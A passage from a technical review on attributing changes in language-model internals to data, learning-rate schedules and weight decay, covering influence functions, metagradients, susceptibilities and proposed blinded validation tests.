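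An internal statistic may respond much more slowly than the loss does. Under AdamW, weight decay alone multiplies a weight by about $e^{-\lambda S_1}$ over a phase, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Even at OLMo's peak learning rate, halving a weight this way takes about 23,000 steps, while the memory in $S_2$ halves in about 700 steps whatever the learning rate. For a statistic that follows the weight norm, $\lambda S_1$ is therefore a more natural measure of time than the memory in $S_2$. The formula of Wang and colleagues has no term for weight decay, and nearly all their runs set it to 0.1, so the formula cannot attribute any change to weight decay.

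The forward area, which is the summed learning rate, may also need correcting. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* describes a loss formula that uses an effective learning rate, adjusted for the size of the weights, in place of the ordinary one. The formula was fitted to runs that used some methods of controlling the weight norm, and it also predicted the loss in runs that used a method absent from the fit. If a driver changes the weight norm, two branches with the same forward area may have moved by different amounts relative to the size of their weights.

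The formula must also allow the statistic to rise and then fall, as massive activations can. With unchanged data and a constant learning rate, the loss formula can only decrease. If the formula couldn't change direction, the fit would wrongly attribute the decline to whichever other term could produce it, perhaps the data shift. Using measured control curves avoids this problem for the old data, but the gap between two branches may also peak.

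The fit must leave out at least one run. For attribution, the most informative run to leave out is a branch with both new data and a cooldown. The formula is then fitted to the control and the branches with only one of the changes, and used to predict the omitted branch. A good prediction would support the assumed interaction, whereas predicting another cooldown on the old data would test only the learning-rate terms. The prediction error should be compared with the noise floor of the statistic, because an $R^2$ near 1 can reflect a large trend that all the branches share. Fitting does not replace the four branches, but it could reduce the number of further runs needed for other schedules and mixtures.

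## Tracing a change through individual updates and training data

Branches and fitted formulas treat a stretch of training as a whole. But a model gets from one checkpoint to the next through individual updates, each of which depends on known text, learning rate and weight decay. Tracking an internal statistic through these updates can show which text raised or lowered it, and when. Tracking is less useful for finding the effect of the learning rate.

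### Adding up the updates

Let $Y(w)$ be an internal statistic of a model with weights $w$, measured on fixed text. Its gradient $\nabla Y$ gives the response of $Y$ to a small change in each weight. In one training step, $Y$ therefore changes by approximately

$$Y(w_{t+1})-Y(w_t) \approx \nabla Y(w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

Substituting the AdamW update and adding up all the steps gives

$$Y(w_T)-Y(w_0) \approx -\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla Y(w_t)\cdot u_t \;-\; \sum_t \eta_t\lambda\,\nabla Y(w_t)\cdot w_t.$$

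The sum containing $u_t$ is the gradient part, and the sum containing $\lambda$ is the weight-decay part.

This calculation uses every update, so checkpoints thousands of steps apart are not enough. A researcher who has the optimizer's running averages and the order of the data can replay the steps between checkpoints and compute $\nabla Y$ at each one. If the fixed text is a tenth the size of a training batch, computing $\nabla Y$ adds roughly a tenth to the compute for the replay.

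The statistic also needs a gradient that changes smoothly. The gradient of a median depends only on the one or two activations in the middle, and it jumps whenever others take their place. An average over the activations near the median would work better.

The weight-decay part omits some of the effect of weight decay. Suppose $Y$ depends on the direction of some weights but not on their overall size, as happens when a normalisation layer follows them. Then $\nabla Y\cdot w = 0$ for those weights, so their weight-decay part is zero. But weight decay still shrinks them, so later gradient steps of the same length turn them further, and the formula counts that extra turning in the gradient part. Comparing branches with and without weight decay, such as those of McClendon and colleagues, measures both effects together.

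The approximation can also miss a change completely. For example, if $Y$ is the squared norm of the weights and the gradient steps are at right angles to the weights, the gradient part is zero because $\nabla Y = 2w$, even though these steps make the norm grow. If the squared norm is steady at 100, with $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay removes 0.006 per step and the gradient steps add 0.006. Over 1,000 steps, the formula predicts a fall of 6, although the squared norm stays at 100.

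Computing $\nabla Y$ halfway between $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ removes the error in this case. The gradient part becomes +6 and the weight-decay part −6. For other statistics, using the midpoint leaves some error, but usually much less than using the starting point.

### Dividing the gradient part between sources

With plain gradient descent, $u_t$ is the batch gradient, the sum of the gradients $g_{s,t}$ from each source of text. The contribution of source $s$ at step $t$ is then $-\eta_t\nabla Y(w_t)\cdot g_{s,t}$, and these contributions add up to the whole gradient part.

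With AdamW, let $m_t$ and $v_t$ be the running averages of the gradient and of its square. The average $m_t$ is still a sum over sources, so a researcher can keep a separate running average $m_{s,t}$ for each one:

$$\nabla Y(w_t)\cdot u_t = \sum_s \nabla Y(w_t)\cdot\frac{m_{s,t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here the division applies to each weight separately, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The contributions still add up exactly, but all sources share the normaliser $\sqrt{v_t}$. The term $v_t$ does not split into one part per source, because squaring the total gradient produces products of gradients from different sources.

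Suppose that, for one weight, web text gives a steady gradient of 3 and code a steady gradient of 1. The normaliser is 4, so $u$ is 1, with web text contributing 0.75 and code 0.25. Without the code, the gradient and the normaliser would both be 3, so $u$ would still be 1, even though code had contributed a quarter of it.

A data source can also shrink the average update even when its own share of that update is zero. If web text gives a steady gradient of 1 while the gradient from code varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3, the normaliser is about 3.2. Web text then contributes about 0.32, and code contributes nothing on average. Without the code, web text would contribute 1, so the code cuts the average update to about a third.

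A source's share is therefore calculated using the normaliser that all sources produced together, so it doesn't show what would have happened without that source. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole batch's gradient when its norm is too large, causes the same problem.

The formula also misattributes delayed effects. If training on code changes the weights early in a way that later makes web text lower the median, the formula attributes the decrease to web text. Similarly, when weight decay shrinks an earlier update, the formula counts that reduction in the weight-decay part at later steps, whereas AdamW's averaging coefficients subtract it from the update itself.

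### Why the learning rate gets no share

The learning rate multiplies every term in both sums, so neither sum has a separate term for it. It accounts for the whole change in the sense that nothing would change if it were zero, but researchers usually want to know how the result would differ under another learning rate schedule.

Multiplying the recorded values of $\nabla Y\cdot(u_t+\lambda w_t)$ by the learning rates of another schedule assumes that training under that schedule would have passed through the same weights. Using checkpoint averaging as a substitute for a cooldown relies on a similar assumption.

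A model with a single weight shows how large the error can be. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12w^2$ and the weight starts at $w = 1$ and is trained for 10 steps of plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.9, so it ends at 0.349, a drop of 0.651. Multiplying the recorded terms by 1.1 predicts that a 10% higher rate would lower the final weight by a further 0.065. The actual further drop would be 0.037, because a weight that falls faster also has smaller gradients later. Finding the effect of a learning rate therefore requires comparing the run with another path through training, or at least calculating how that path would differ.

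### A weak correlation in practice

At realistic step sizes, the leading term may explain little even of the part of a change that the formula covers. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, though for loss and not activations. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and reduced compute by skipping the gradient of any image whose loss had become stable.

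To judge stability, they recorded the loss $L_i$ of each image once per epoch, meaning one pass through the training set, and calculated

$$\Delta^2L_i = L_i^{(t)} - 2L_i^{(t-1)} + L_i^{(t-2)}.$$

This second difference measures how much the change in loss itself changed from one epoch to the next. If $g_i$ is the gradient for image $i$ and $g$ the gradient for the whole training set, one step of gradient descent changes $L_i$ by about $-\eta\,g_i\cdot g$. The first-order prediction for the second difference is therefore

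$$\eta\left[(g_i\cdot g)^{(t-2)} - (g_i\cdot g)^{(t-1)}\right].$$

As the step size approaches zero, this term should dominate the curvature terms. At the step sizes tested, its correlation with the observed second difference was only 0.23 to 0.37, so a linear fit would account for 5% to 14% of the variation.

This test is harsher than a test of an account of activations would be, because taking a second difference removes much of the steady trend and leaves proportionally more noise. The theory also treats each epoch as a single step of gradient descent on all the data, while the classifiers took many steps per epoch on small batches, using momentum or an Adam-type optimizer. Following every update should work better, but the result is still a good reason to compare the sum of the first-order terms with the measured change in $Y$. For example, if the terms add up to −2 and the median fell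 by 3, a third of the change is still unexplained.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid following the path. They estimate how a trained model would differ if one training sample had counted slightly more. Let $R(w)$ be the average training loss, and let $\hat w$ be the weights that minimise it. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the loss on sample $z$ moves the minimum to new weights, where the total gradient is again zero:

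$$\nabla R(\hat w_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat w_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the gradient $\nabla R$ at the new weights is approximately $H(\hat w_\varepsilon-\hat w)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Solving for the shift in the weights and multiplying by $\nabla Y$ gives the influence of the sample on the statistic:

$$I(z) = -\nabla Y^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

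The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. In directions where the loss curves steeply, this constraint is strong, so one extra sample hardly moves the weights.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is true of a language model partway through pretraining. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, so influence functions can compare training samples but not learning rate schedules.

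The Hessian is also far too large to compute directly. For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, a common approximation assumes that $x$ is independent of the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. The Hessian then becomes

$$H \approx A\otimes S,\qquad A = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top],\quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Its inverse is simply $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that this approximation gives but estimates the curvature along each one again, using gradients from individual samples.

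### Tracing attention heads to training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to the inside of a language model. They replaced the usual test loss with a score for one attention head and restricted the calculation to the weights of that head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_C L(z)^\top\,\hat H_C^{-1}\,\nabla_C f.$$

The subscript $C$ marks the head's own weights, $\hat H_C$ is the EK-FAC approximation for them, and $f$ measures what the head does. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head.

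The restriction makes the Hessian manageable. In the smallest model, the matrices that determine where one head attends contain 8,192 weights, so their full Hessian would have 67 million entries. The two matrices $A$ and $S$ have about 20,000 entries in total.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared before and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. They built test sequences by repeating blocks of random tokens, and let $f$ be the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token. They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

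They trained four Pythia models from scratch, following the original recipe but saving checkpoints more often around the time the heads formed. They then scored every training sample in that period, without subsampling. For induction heads, the scale of the work was as follows:

| Model | Steps covered | Samples scored | Top samples duplicated | GPU hours for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 11.6 |
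| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 47.3 |

Scoring took 384 hours on A100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but Chen and colleagues did not retrain that model to check the scores.

They tested the scores in the Pythia models by changing the data and retraining. In one set of runs, they excluded the gradients of the highest-scoring samples (80,000 samples for induction heads in the 160M model). In another, they inserted extra copies of the top samples at a chosen step (step 900 in the 14M model). Random sets of the same size served as controls.

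Excluding the top samples delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and adding copies of them sped it up. Excluding random samples had a negligible effect, and adding copies of random samples did not produce the same speed-up. The experiment is some of the most direct evidence available that particular training text changed a model's internals, because the measured outcome was an internal statistic, the share of attention that the head gave to the correct earlier position. The results also include effects that the scores leave out, such as the shared normaliser, because samples whose gradients are excluded should no longer contribute to it.

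High-scoring samples often contained repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless repeated strings. But repetition alone did not explain the effect. Chen and colleagues built a stricter control that used the same repeated word fragments as the top samples and accounted for the samples' entropy and subject area. Inserting the control text strengthened the heads less than inserting the top samples did.

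They also had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring samples of the 14M model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score from 0.432 to 0.485 in the 14M model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the 160M model. Synthetic text based on the 160M model's own top samples raised that model's score only to 0.521. The published comparison doesn't show how much these scores vary across training seeds, so gains of this size are less certain than the general pattern of the removal and duplication tests.

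### What the data changed

The selected text mostly affected when the heads formed. Runs with and without the top samples eventually reached similar scores, and in one test the induction score still rose when Chen and colleagues excluded 95% of the samples for part of the critical period. High-scoring samples were also spread evenly through that period. When the researchers replaced the top samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier or later steps, the replacements worked better than random text. The sudden appearance of an induction head therefore doesn't show that unusual data arrived at that moment.

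The influence score counts only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. An induction head usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and text that strengthens the earlier head may help the induction head without getting a high score for it. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole route but decided this would make the scores too noisy and mix up the two heads.

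Measuring only one head can also mislead, because another may take over its function. In the 14M model, the experiments moved most heads in the same direction. In the 160M model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Someone who measured only that head might conclude that the new data had removed the ability, when other heads had taken it over.

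The models' ability to use long contexts also rose and fell with the strength of their induction heads. Chen and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that the heads support the skill, though they acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders. This evidence is weaker than the tests of the data's effect on the heads, because the same text could have affected the heads and the skill independently.

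Influence scores could in principle also address a change of data mixture. Adding up the scores of all samples from one source would estimate how the head responds when that source gets slightly more weight. The effect of a large change is harder to estimate because the formula assumes that the weights hardly move. All the runs followed the original Pythia learning-rate schedule, so they do not show whether the same text would matter as much under a different schedule.

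### Differentiating through a whole run

A metagradient is the derivative of a training outcome with respect to the settings of the training run, including the learning rate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write training as a sequence of steps

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t,z),$$

where $s_t$ contains the weights and the optimizer's running averages, and $z$ contains the settings. If $\phi(s_T)$ is the outcome at the end of training, its derivative is

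$$\frac{d\phi}{dz} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z}.$$

The right-hand factor measures how a setting directly changes one step. The other factor measures how that small change would carry through the remaining steps to the final outcome. The first-order account of an internal statistic replaces this second factor with $\nabla Y$ at the current weights, so it leaves out the change's effects on later steps.

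For AdamW, let $p_{t+1}$ be the derivative of the final $Y$ with respect to the weights just after step $t$. The metagradient is $-p_{t+1}\cdot(u_t+\lambda w_t)$ for the learning rate at that step and $-\sum_t\eta_t\,p_{t+1}\cdot w_t$ for the weight-decay strength. For data, the metagradient is taken with respect to a weight on each training sample. Adam's normaliser is part of $h_t$, so the derivative includes how one source affects the step size of the others. The same method can compare the effects of small changes in the data, the learning rate and weight decay.

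In the example with a single weight, metagradients predict the effect of a higher learning rate much better than reusing the recorded updates does:

| Change in learning rate | Reusing recorded updates | Metagradient | Actual further fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Twice as high | 0.651 | 0.387 | 0.241 |

A derivative describes only what happens near the current setting, so the prediction is close for a small change but poor for a doubling. A cooldown to zero is also a large change, so the prediction could be poor there too.

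One way to handle a large change would be to move from one recipe to the other in small steps, changing the data and the learning rate together and adding up the effects of each. If training responds smoothly, the two totals sum to the full difference, but each total depends on the route taken. In the earlier invented example of new data and a cooldown, changing both in equal proportion would give the Shapley shares (−9 and −13), provided that the interaction grew as the product of the two changes. This method would require metagradients at many intermediate recipes.

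### Cost and smoothness

Calculating metagradients directly requires storing every intermediate state of training. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm instead saves a few states and repeats parts of training to recover the rest. For $T$ steps and a chosen number $k$, it runs training $1+\log_k T$ times and stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states. With 10,000 steps and $k = 10$, it runs training five times and stores roughly 40 states. The data order and all other randomness must be identical each time. Differentiating through a gradient step also takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

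Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion weights, and the method works over thousands of training steps. That could be enough for a branch, but a full pretraining run has hundreds of thousands of steps. With only two or three drivers to test, extra branches probably take less compute, and they measure the effect of the full change. Metagradients are more useful when there are many settings, such as a separate learning rate for every step or a weight for every document.

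A more serious problem is that ordinary training often gives metagradients that are infinite or useless. The outcome can change so erratically with the settings that its slope at one point is almost no help in predicting the outcome at nearby settings. Engstrom and colleagues check for this by training three times, changing a setting by the same small amount between runs, and comparing how each weight responds to the two changes. If most weights move in the same direction after both changes, the metagradient is likely to be useful.

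Widening an image classifier, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its output made its training smoother. Such adjustments limit what attribution can show, because the result describes the adjusted training run and may not apply to the original one.

One experiment suggests that some results carry over to ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images to damage an adjusted classifier as much as possible, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. When they added the same altered images to the training set of an ordinary classifier, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

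They also improved the learning rate schedule of a small image classifier, starting from a constant rate. After 50 steps, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 from a conventional search. In all these experiments the outcome was the loss or accuracy of a model. The method allows any outcome that has a gradient with respect to the weights, so a smooth summary of activations would qualify, but these experiments did not test how well the method would work for one.

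Engstrom and colleagues point out that influence functions and similar methods can differentiate only with respect to settings that appear in the loss function, which they say include weight decay but not the learning rate. Weight decay appears in the loss only when it is added as a penalty. AdamW applies it outside the loss, so measuring its effect under AdamW would need either a metagradient or a branch.

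### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities measure how a part of a model would respond to a small shift in the training data, without any retraining. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow the idea from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility describes a material's response to a weak magnetic field. They consider many sets of weights close to a checkpoint $w^*$, giving each one the probability

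$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

Weights with a low loss are more likely, and $\gamma$ keeps them near the checkpoint. The number of samples $n$ and the constant $\beta$ set how strongly the loss affects their probability.

Now replace a small fraction $h$ of the training data with text from another source, whose loss is $L'$. The average of any quantity $\phi(w)$ over these weights then changes, and its susceptibility is

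$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\,L'-L).$$

The covariance is calculated with the original data, so we don't need to train on the new mixture. Suppose, for example, that $\phi$ is the median activation and that two sets of weights are equally likely. In the first, the median is 9 and $L'-L$ is 0.30. In the second, the median is 11 and $L'-L$ is 0.20, so the weights that suit the new text better have the larger median. The covariance is −0.05 and the susceptibility is +0.05, so a shift towards the new text should raise the median.

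Baker and colleagues chose one attention head at a time, varied only its weights, and let $\phi$ be the resulting increase in loss rather than a measure of activations. They sampled nearby weights by starting from the checkpoint and taking gradient steps with added random noise. Most of the computation goes into this sampling and into computing the losses at each sampled set of weights. The same samples can be reused for many new datasets.

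Their model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLPs. They measured how each head responded to individual tokens from different kinds of text. A single pattern, shared by the heads in a layer, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The much smaller differences between heads still separated known groups, including the induction heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M and finds clusters of tokens that correspond to recognisable patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code.

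Susceptibilities can compare possible data changes at one checkpoint, but they can't compare learning-rate schedules. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, Adam's normaliser or the training order. It pulls the weights towards the checkpoint, whereas weight decay pulls them towards zero. It also assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum and that the sampled weights resemble those that further training would reach. During a cooldown, when the learning rate limits how far the weights can move, a head could respond much less to new data than its susceptibility suggests.

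## Testing whether an attribution is right

A regression, a fitted formula or an influence score will divide a change among the drivers even when its assumptions are false. Researchers therefore have to check the division against training runs they did not use to calculate it. The tests for doing this differ in how much they rule out.

### From prediction to a planted cause

The weakest test of an attribution is to predict the statistic in a new run. Suppose the median activation fell by 12 in a run that introduced new data and a cooldown together, and a researcher attributes the whole fall to the cooldown. The researcher can test this by running a cooldown on the old data. If the median then falls by 3 instead of 12, the attribution is wrong as stated, although the cooldown might have a larger effect in combination with the new data. Another run with both changes would not test the attribution,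 because the median would fall again whichever change was responsible.

A researcher can also vary the driver in steps, for example by ending the cooldown at 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the peak learning rate. A response that grows steadily is hard to explain by an accident in one branch. The weight-decay sweep by McClendon and colleagues was such a test. If the statistic doesn't respond anywhere in a range that includes the driver's original change, the driver probably didn't cause the change in the statistic on its own. An uneven response is weaker evidence against the attribution, since some drivers may act only beyond a threshold. In the cooldown example, even a smooth response leaves some doubt under AdamW, because lowering the learning rate also weakens weight decay.

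Reversing the driver is a more demanding test. After a cooldown, one branch returns to the peak learning rate and another stays at the low rate. If the median recovers only in the branch where the rate went back up, a steady trend in the run cannot explain both the fall and the recovery. If the median stays low in both, the driver may still have caused the fall. Training may have made a lasting change, or the branch may have been too short for the weights to regrow.

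A control run, in which none of the suspected causes changes, tests the attribution method. If the method still identifies a cause, its noise floor is too low or it counts an ordinary trend as an effect, and its other results become doubtful.

A measured change can also come from the control. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) counted the groups of attention weights in Pythia-70M whose next movement stayed closer to the directions of their recent updates than 95% of random regroupings of the same weights. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the count fell from 51 to 3. But the typical share of movement outside the recent directions hardly changed in the real groups (0.996 before, 0.995 after). The random regroupings had become more predictable, which lowered the threshold from 0.99 to 0.72, so it would have been a mistake to attribute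 the drop to a disruption in the real groups.

The strongest test is to plant a known cause and see whether the method finds it. Wilam did this by adding artificial settlings to curves that had already been recorded. Planting the cause during training is more realistic, because the model then produces the response to it. If a method misses the planted cause, or attributes the change to a cause that was absent, there is little reason to trust it when the cause is unknown. Wang, Tang and Qi list a blind audit of 12 vision runs, with the training settings withheld from the analysts, but report no score for it. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment.

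### A proposed planted-cause test

The test trains six small models, differing only in random seed, at a constant learning rate up to the same step. Four branches then continue from each checkpoint, following the branching protocol described earlier. One changes nothing, one switches to new data, one starts lowering the learning rate linearly to zero, and one makes both changes at the same step.

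All 24 branches have the same length and $\lambda$. The researcher records the median and other activation statistics every 100 steps. The researcher fixes the noise floor and the scoring rules before anyone sees the results.

Someone outside the analysis gives each branch a random code and keeps the key. Each analyst receives the measurements for one branch at a time, without the training loss, the learning rates or the names of the data sources, since these could reveal the label. No analyst sees two branches of the same model, because comparing them would reveal much of the answer. The 24 branches therefore require four analysts, or one program that processes each branch separately.

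For each branch, the analyst states which drivers changed and predicts where the median would have ended without each change. These predictions are checked against the model's other branches. Suppose the medians end at the values from the earlier invented example: 100 with no change, 94 with new data, 90 with a cooldown and 78 with both. If an analyst is given the branch with both changes and attributes the whole fall to the cooldown, they would predict 100 without the cooldown and 78 without the new data. The correct values are 94 and 90, so the errors are 6 and 12.

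The score has three parts:

- **Direction:** the share of real effects for which the analyst gives the right sign. Guessing would get about half of them right.
- **Size:** the average error of the predicted medians, compared with the error from always predicting that the driver had no effect.
- **False attributions:** the number of times the analyst reports an effect of a driver that did not change. Each unchanged branch gives two opportunities for this and each branch with a single change gives one, which makes 24 in all.

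Making no false attributions in the 24 opportunities would be only limited evidence that a method's error rate is low. If the opportunities were independent, a method with a true error rate of 12% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors. Opportunities within the same model are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat greater.

The pattern of errors matters too. If a method does well on branches with one change but badly on branches with both, it can detect each driver but cannot separate them, so it is unsuitable for a run in which they changed together.

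Some methods, such as adding up the updates, need the learning rates and gradients, which reveal the label. The final medians of the other branches can stay hidden, so the test of size is still fair. It would also help to include a few branches with an unlisted cause, such as emptying the optimizer's running averages, and to allow the answer "something else". A method that always chooses between data and learning rate would fail on those branches.

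### How many matched pairs the test needs

Two branches of the same model that differ in one driver form a matched pair. Let $\delta$ be the average effect of the driver, and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference across pairs from independently trained models. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation gives

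$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With an effect of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, $n$ is 3.5, so the test needs about four pairs.

However, the formula treats the standard deviation as known. In practice, the researcher has to estimate it from the same few differences. A paired t-test allows for this uncertainty, but its power is only about 53% with four pairs, 71% with five and 83% with six, so the proposed test uses six models. It would need about 16 models for an effect of 1.5.

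Detecting an interaction takes more runs. If the two paired differences used to calculate it vary independently, its standard deviation is about 2.8, and detecting an interaction of 3 would take about ten models, each with all four branches.

The spread should come from a pilot with the same kinds of branches. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) reports that a model's sensitivity to its random seed depends strongly on the hyperparameters. A spread measured at a constant learning rate may therefore be wrong for a cooldown.

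### Why many checkpoints do not replace repeated runs

It is tempting to get a larger sample by using 100 checkpoints from each branch. But those checkpoints share the same seed and the same accidents of training. If the difference within a pair varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma_m$ and between checkpoints with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the variance of its average over $k$ checkpoints is at best

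$$\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{k}.$$

Averaging more checkpoints reduces only the variation between checkpoints, not the variation between models. For example, a total standard deviation of 2 might consist of 1.8 between models and 0.87 between checkpoints. Averaging 100 checkpoints then lowers the total to 1.8. A researcher who counted the checkpoints as independent runs would calculate a standard error of 0.087. Even with no real effect, the measured difference would typically be around 20 times that standard error.

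*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of how far training runs can differ. It compares the original run and nine new runs of each of five Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights. One measure was how often runs gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between runs with different seeds stayed at around 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training, while each run's answers moved closer to its own final answers. Later checkpoints of one run can therefore become more consistent with each other without becoming a better guide to other runs.

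Two of the ten runs of the largest model were also outliers, and both had sudden spikes in loss. A researcher who picked one of the ten at random would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier.

Some internal properties vary less. Probes for linguistic information gave similar results across the seeds, so a study of that information might need fewer repeats. The timing of a change needs particular care, because two models compared at the same step could show a large difference when one has merely reached a stage of training sooner. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four seeds of a small language model developed a similar overall organisation, with slightly different boundaries between stages.

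### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score, a standard test for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The test requires retraining the model on many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, so five seeds for each would mean training 500 models.

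Let $\tau(z)$ be the influence that a method assigns to training sample $z$. Its prediction for a subset $S$ is the sum

$$G(S) = \sum_{z\in S}\tau(z).$$

The actual outcome $F(S)$ is a result, such as the loss on one test input, averaged over models retrained on that subset. The score is the rank correlation between $G(S)$ and $F(S)$ across the subsets, usually averaged over many test inputs. It equals 1 if the method puts all the subsets in the right order.

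Noise between seeds makes good methods look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate the size of this effect. If $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation without noise and $R$ the number of seeds per subset, the correlation becomes

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}},$$

where $\nu$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Its median over test inputs was 3.43 for a classifier of small photographs, 0.19 for a BERT model that judged whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for a GPT-2 language model. At $\nu = 3.43$, a perfect method would appear to have a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five.

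To correct for this, Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from at least two seeds per subset and subtract it from the variance of the outcomes. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also published the outputs of their retrained models, so scoring new methods should take less compute. A similar correction would be useful for internal statistics if they vary as much between seeds.

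The score can also apply to whole sources of data. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses subsets of contributors instead of subsets of samples and predicts properties of the whole image-generating model. Attributing a median activation to the sources in a data mixture would have the same form.

The score reveals little about joint effects because each prediction is a sum of individual influences. Suppose a statistic rises only when the training data combine source A or B with source C or D. Four of the six possible pairs then raise it, but A with B and C with D do not. The four sources play equivalent roles, so a method that treats them alike gives them equal influence and predicts the same result for every pair. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that sums of individual scores can discard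 joint effects, and that predicting the result for each subset directly preserves them better. Because the score is a rank correlation, it would also stay the same if every prediction were ten times too large.

For the present question, the main gap is that the test doesn't vary the learning-rate schedule. *Daunce* (2025) defines the predicted outcome for one set of hyperparameters and averages only over the randomness of training. All the retrained models therefore share a schedule, and even a perfect score doesn't show whether the method would rank the subsets correctly under a different one. The experiments on the timing of mathematical text showed that the ranking can change with the schedule when the outcome is loss. *TRAK* checks a different condition, the size of the subsets, and its scores were highly correlated whether the subsets contained half or three quarters of the data.

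One extension would be to retrain on the same subsets both with a constant learning rate and with a cooldown, then score the method separately on each schedule. Combining the schedules in one correlation could be misleading, because a method might score well just by predicting that cooldowns lower the statistic. A stricter test would be whether the method can predict how much the cooldown changes the outcome for each subset.

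### Other optimizers, schedules and model sizes

An attribution can also be right for one kind of training and wrong for another. Wang, Tang and Qi's study allows comparisons between kinds of training, although it measures weight updates rather than activations. They asked how well a model's recent updates predict its later ones. One of their measures, sign agreement, is the share of weights that move in the same direction over the next five checkpoints as in their latest update. Random movement would give 0.5.

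The main set of vision runs combined five network designs with six optimizer settings. Each of the 30 models trained for 50 passes through CIFAR-10 under a cosine learning-rate schedule. Further runs varied the data, learning rate, schedule and other settings, bringing the total to 139 vision runs. The language models were public Pythia checkpoints, mainly those with 70, 160 and 410 million weights.

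Biases and normalisation parameters moved more predictably than weight matrices. Their sign agreement was higher in 29 of 32 matched comparisons, and a linear model fitted to recent updates forecast their direction more accurately in all 32.

The Pythia checkpoints alone could not rule out weight decay as the cause of this contrast in forecast accuracy, because Pythia's developers applied weight decay to the matrices but not to biases or normalisation parameters. Most of the vision models were trained without weight decay and showed the same contrast, so weight decay is not necessary for it.

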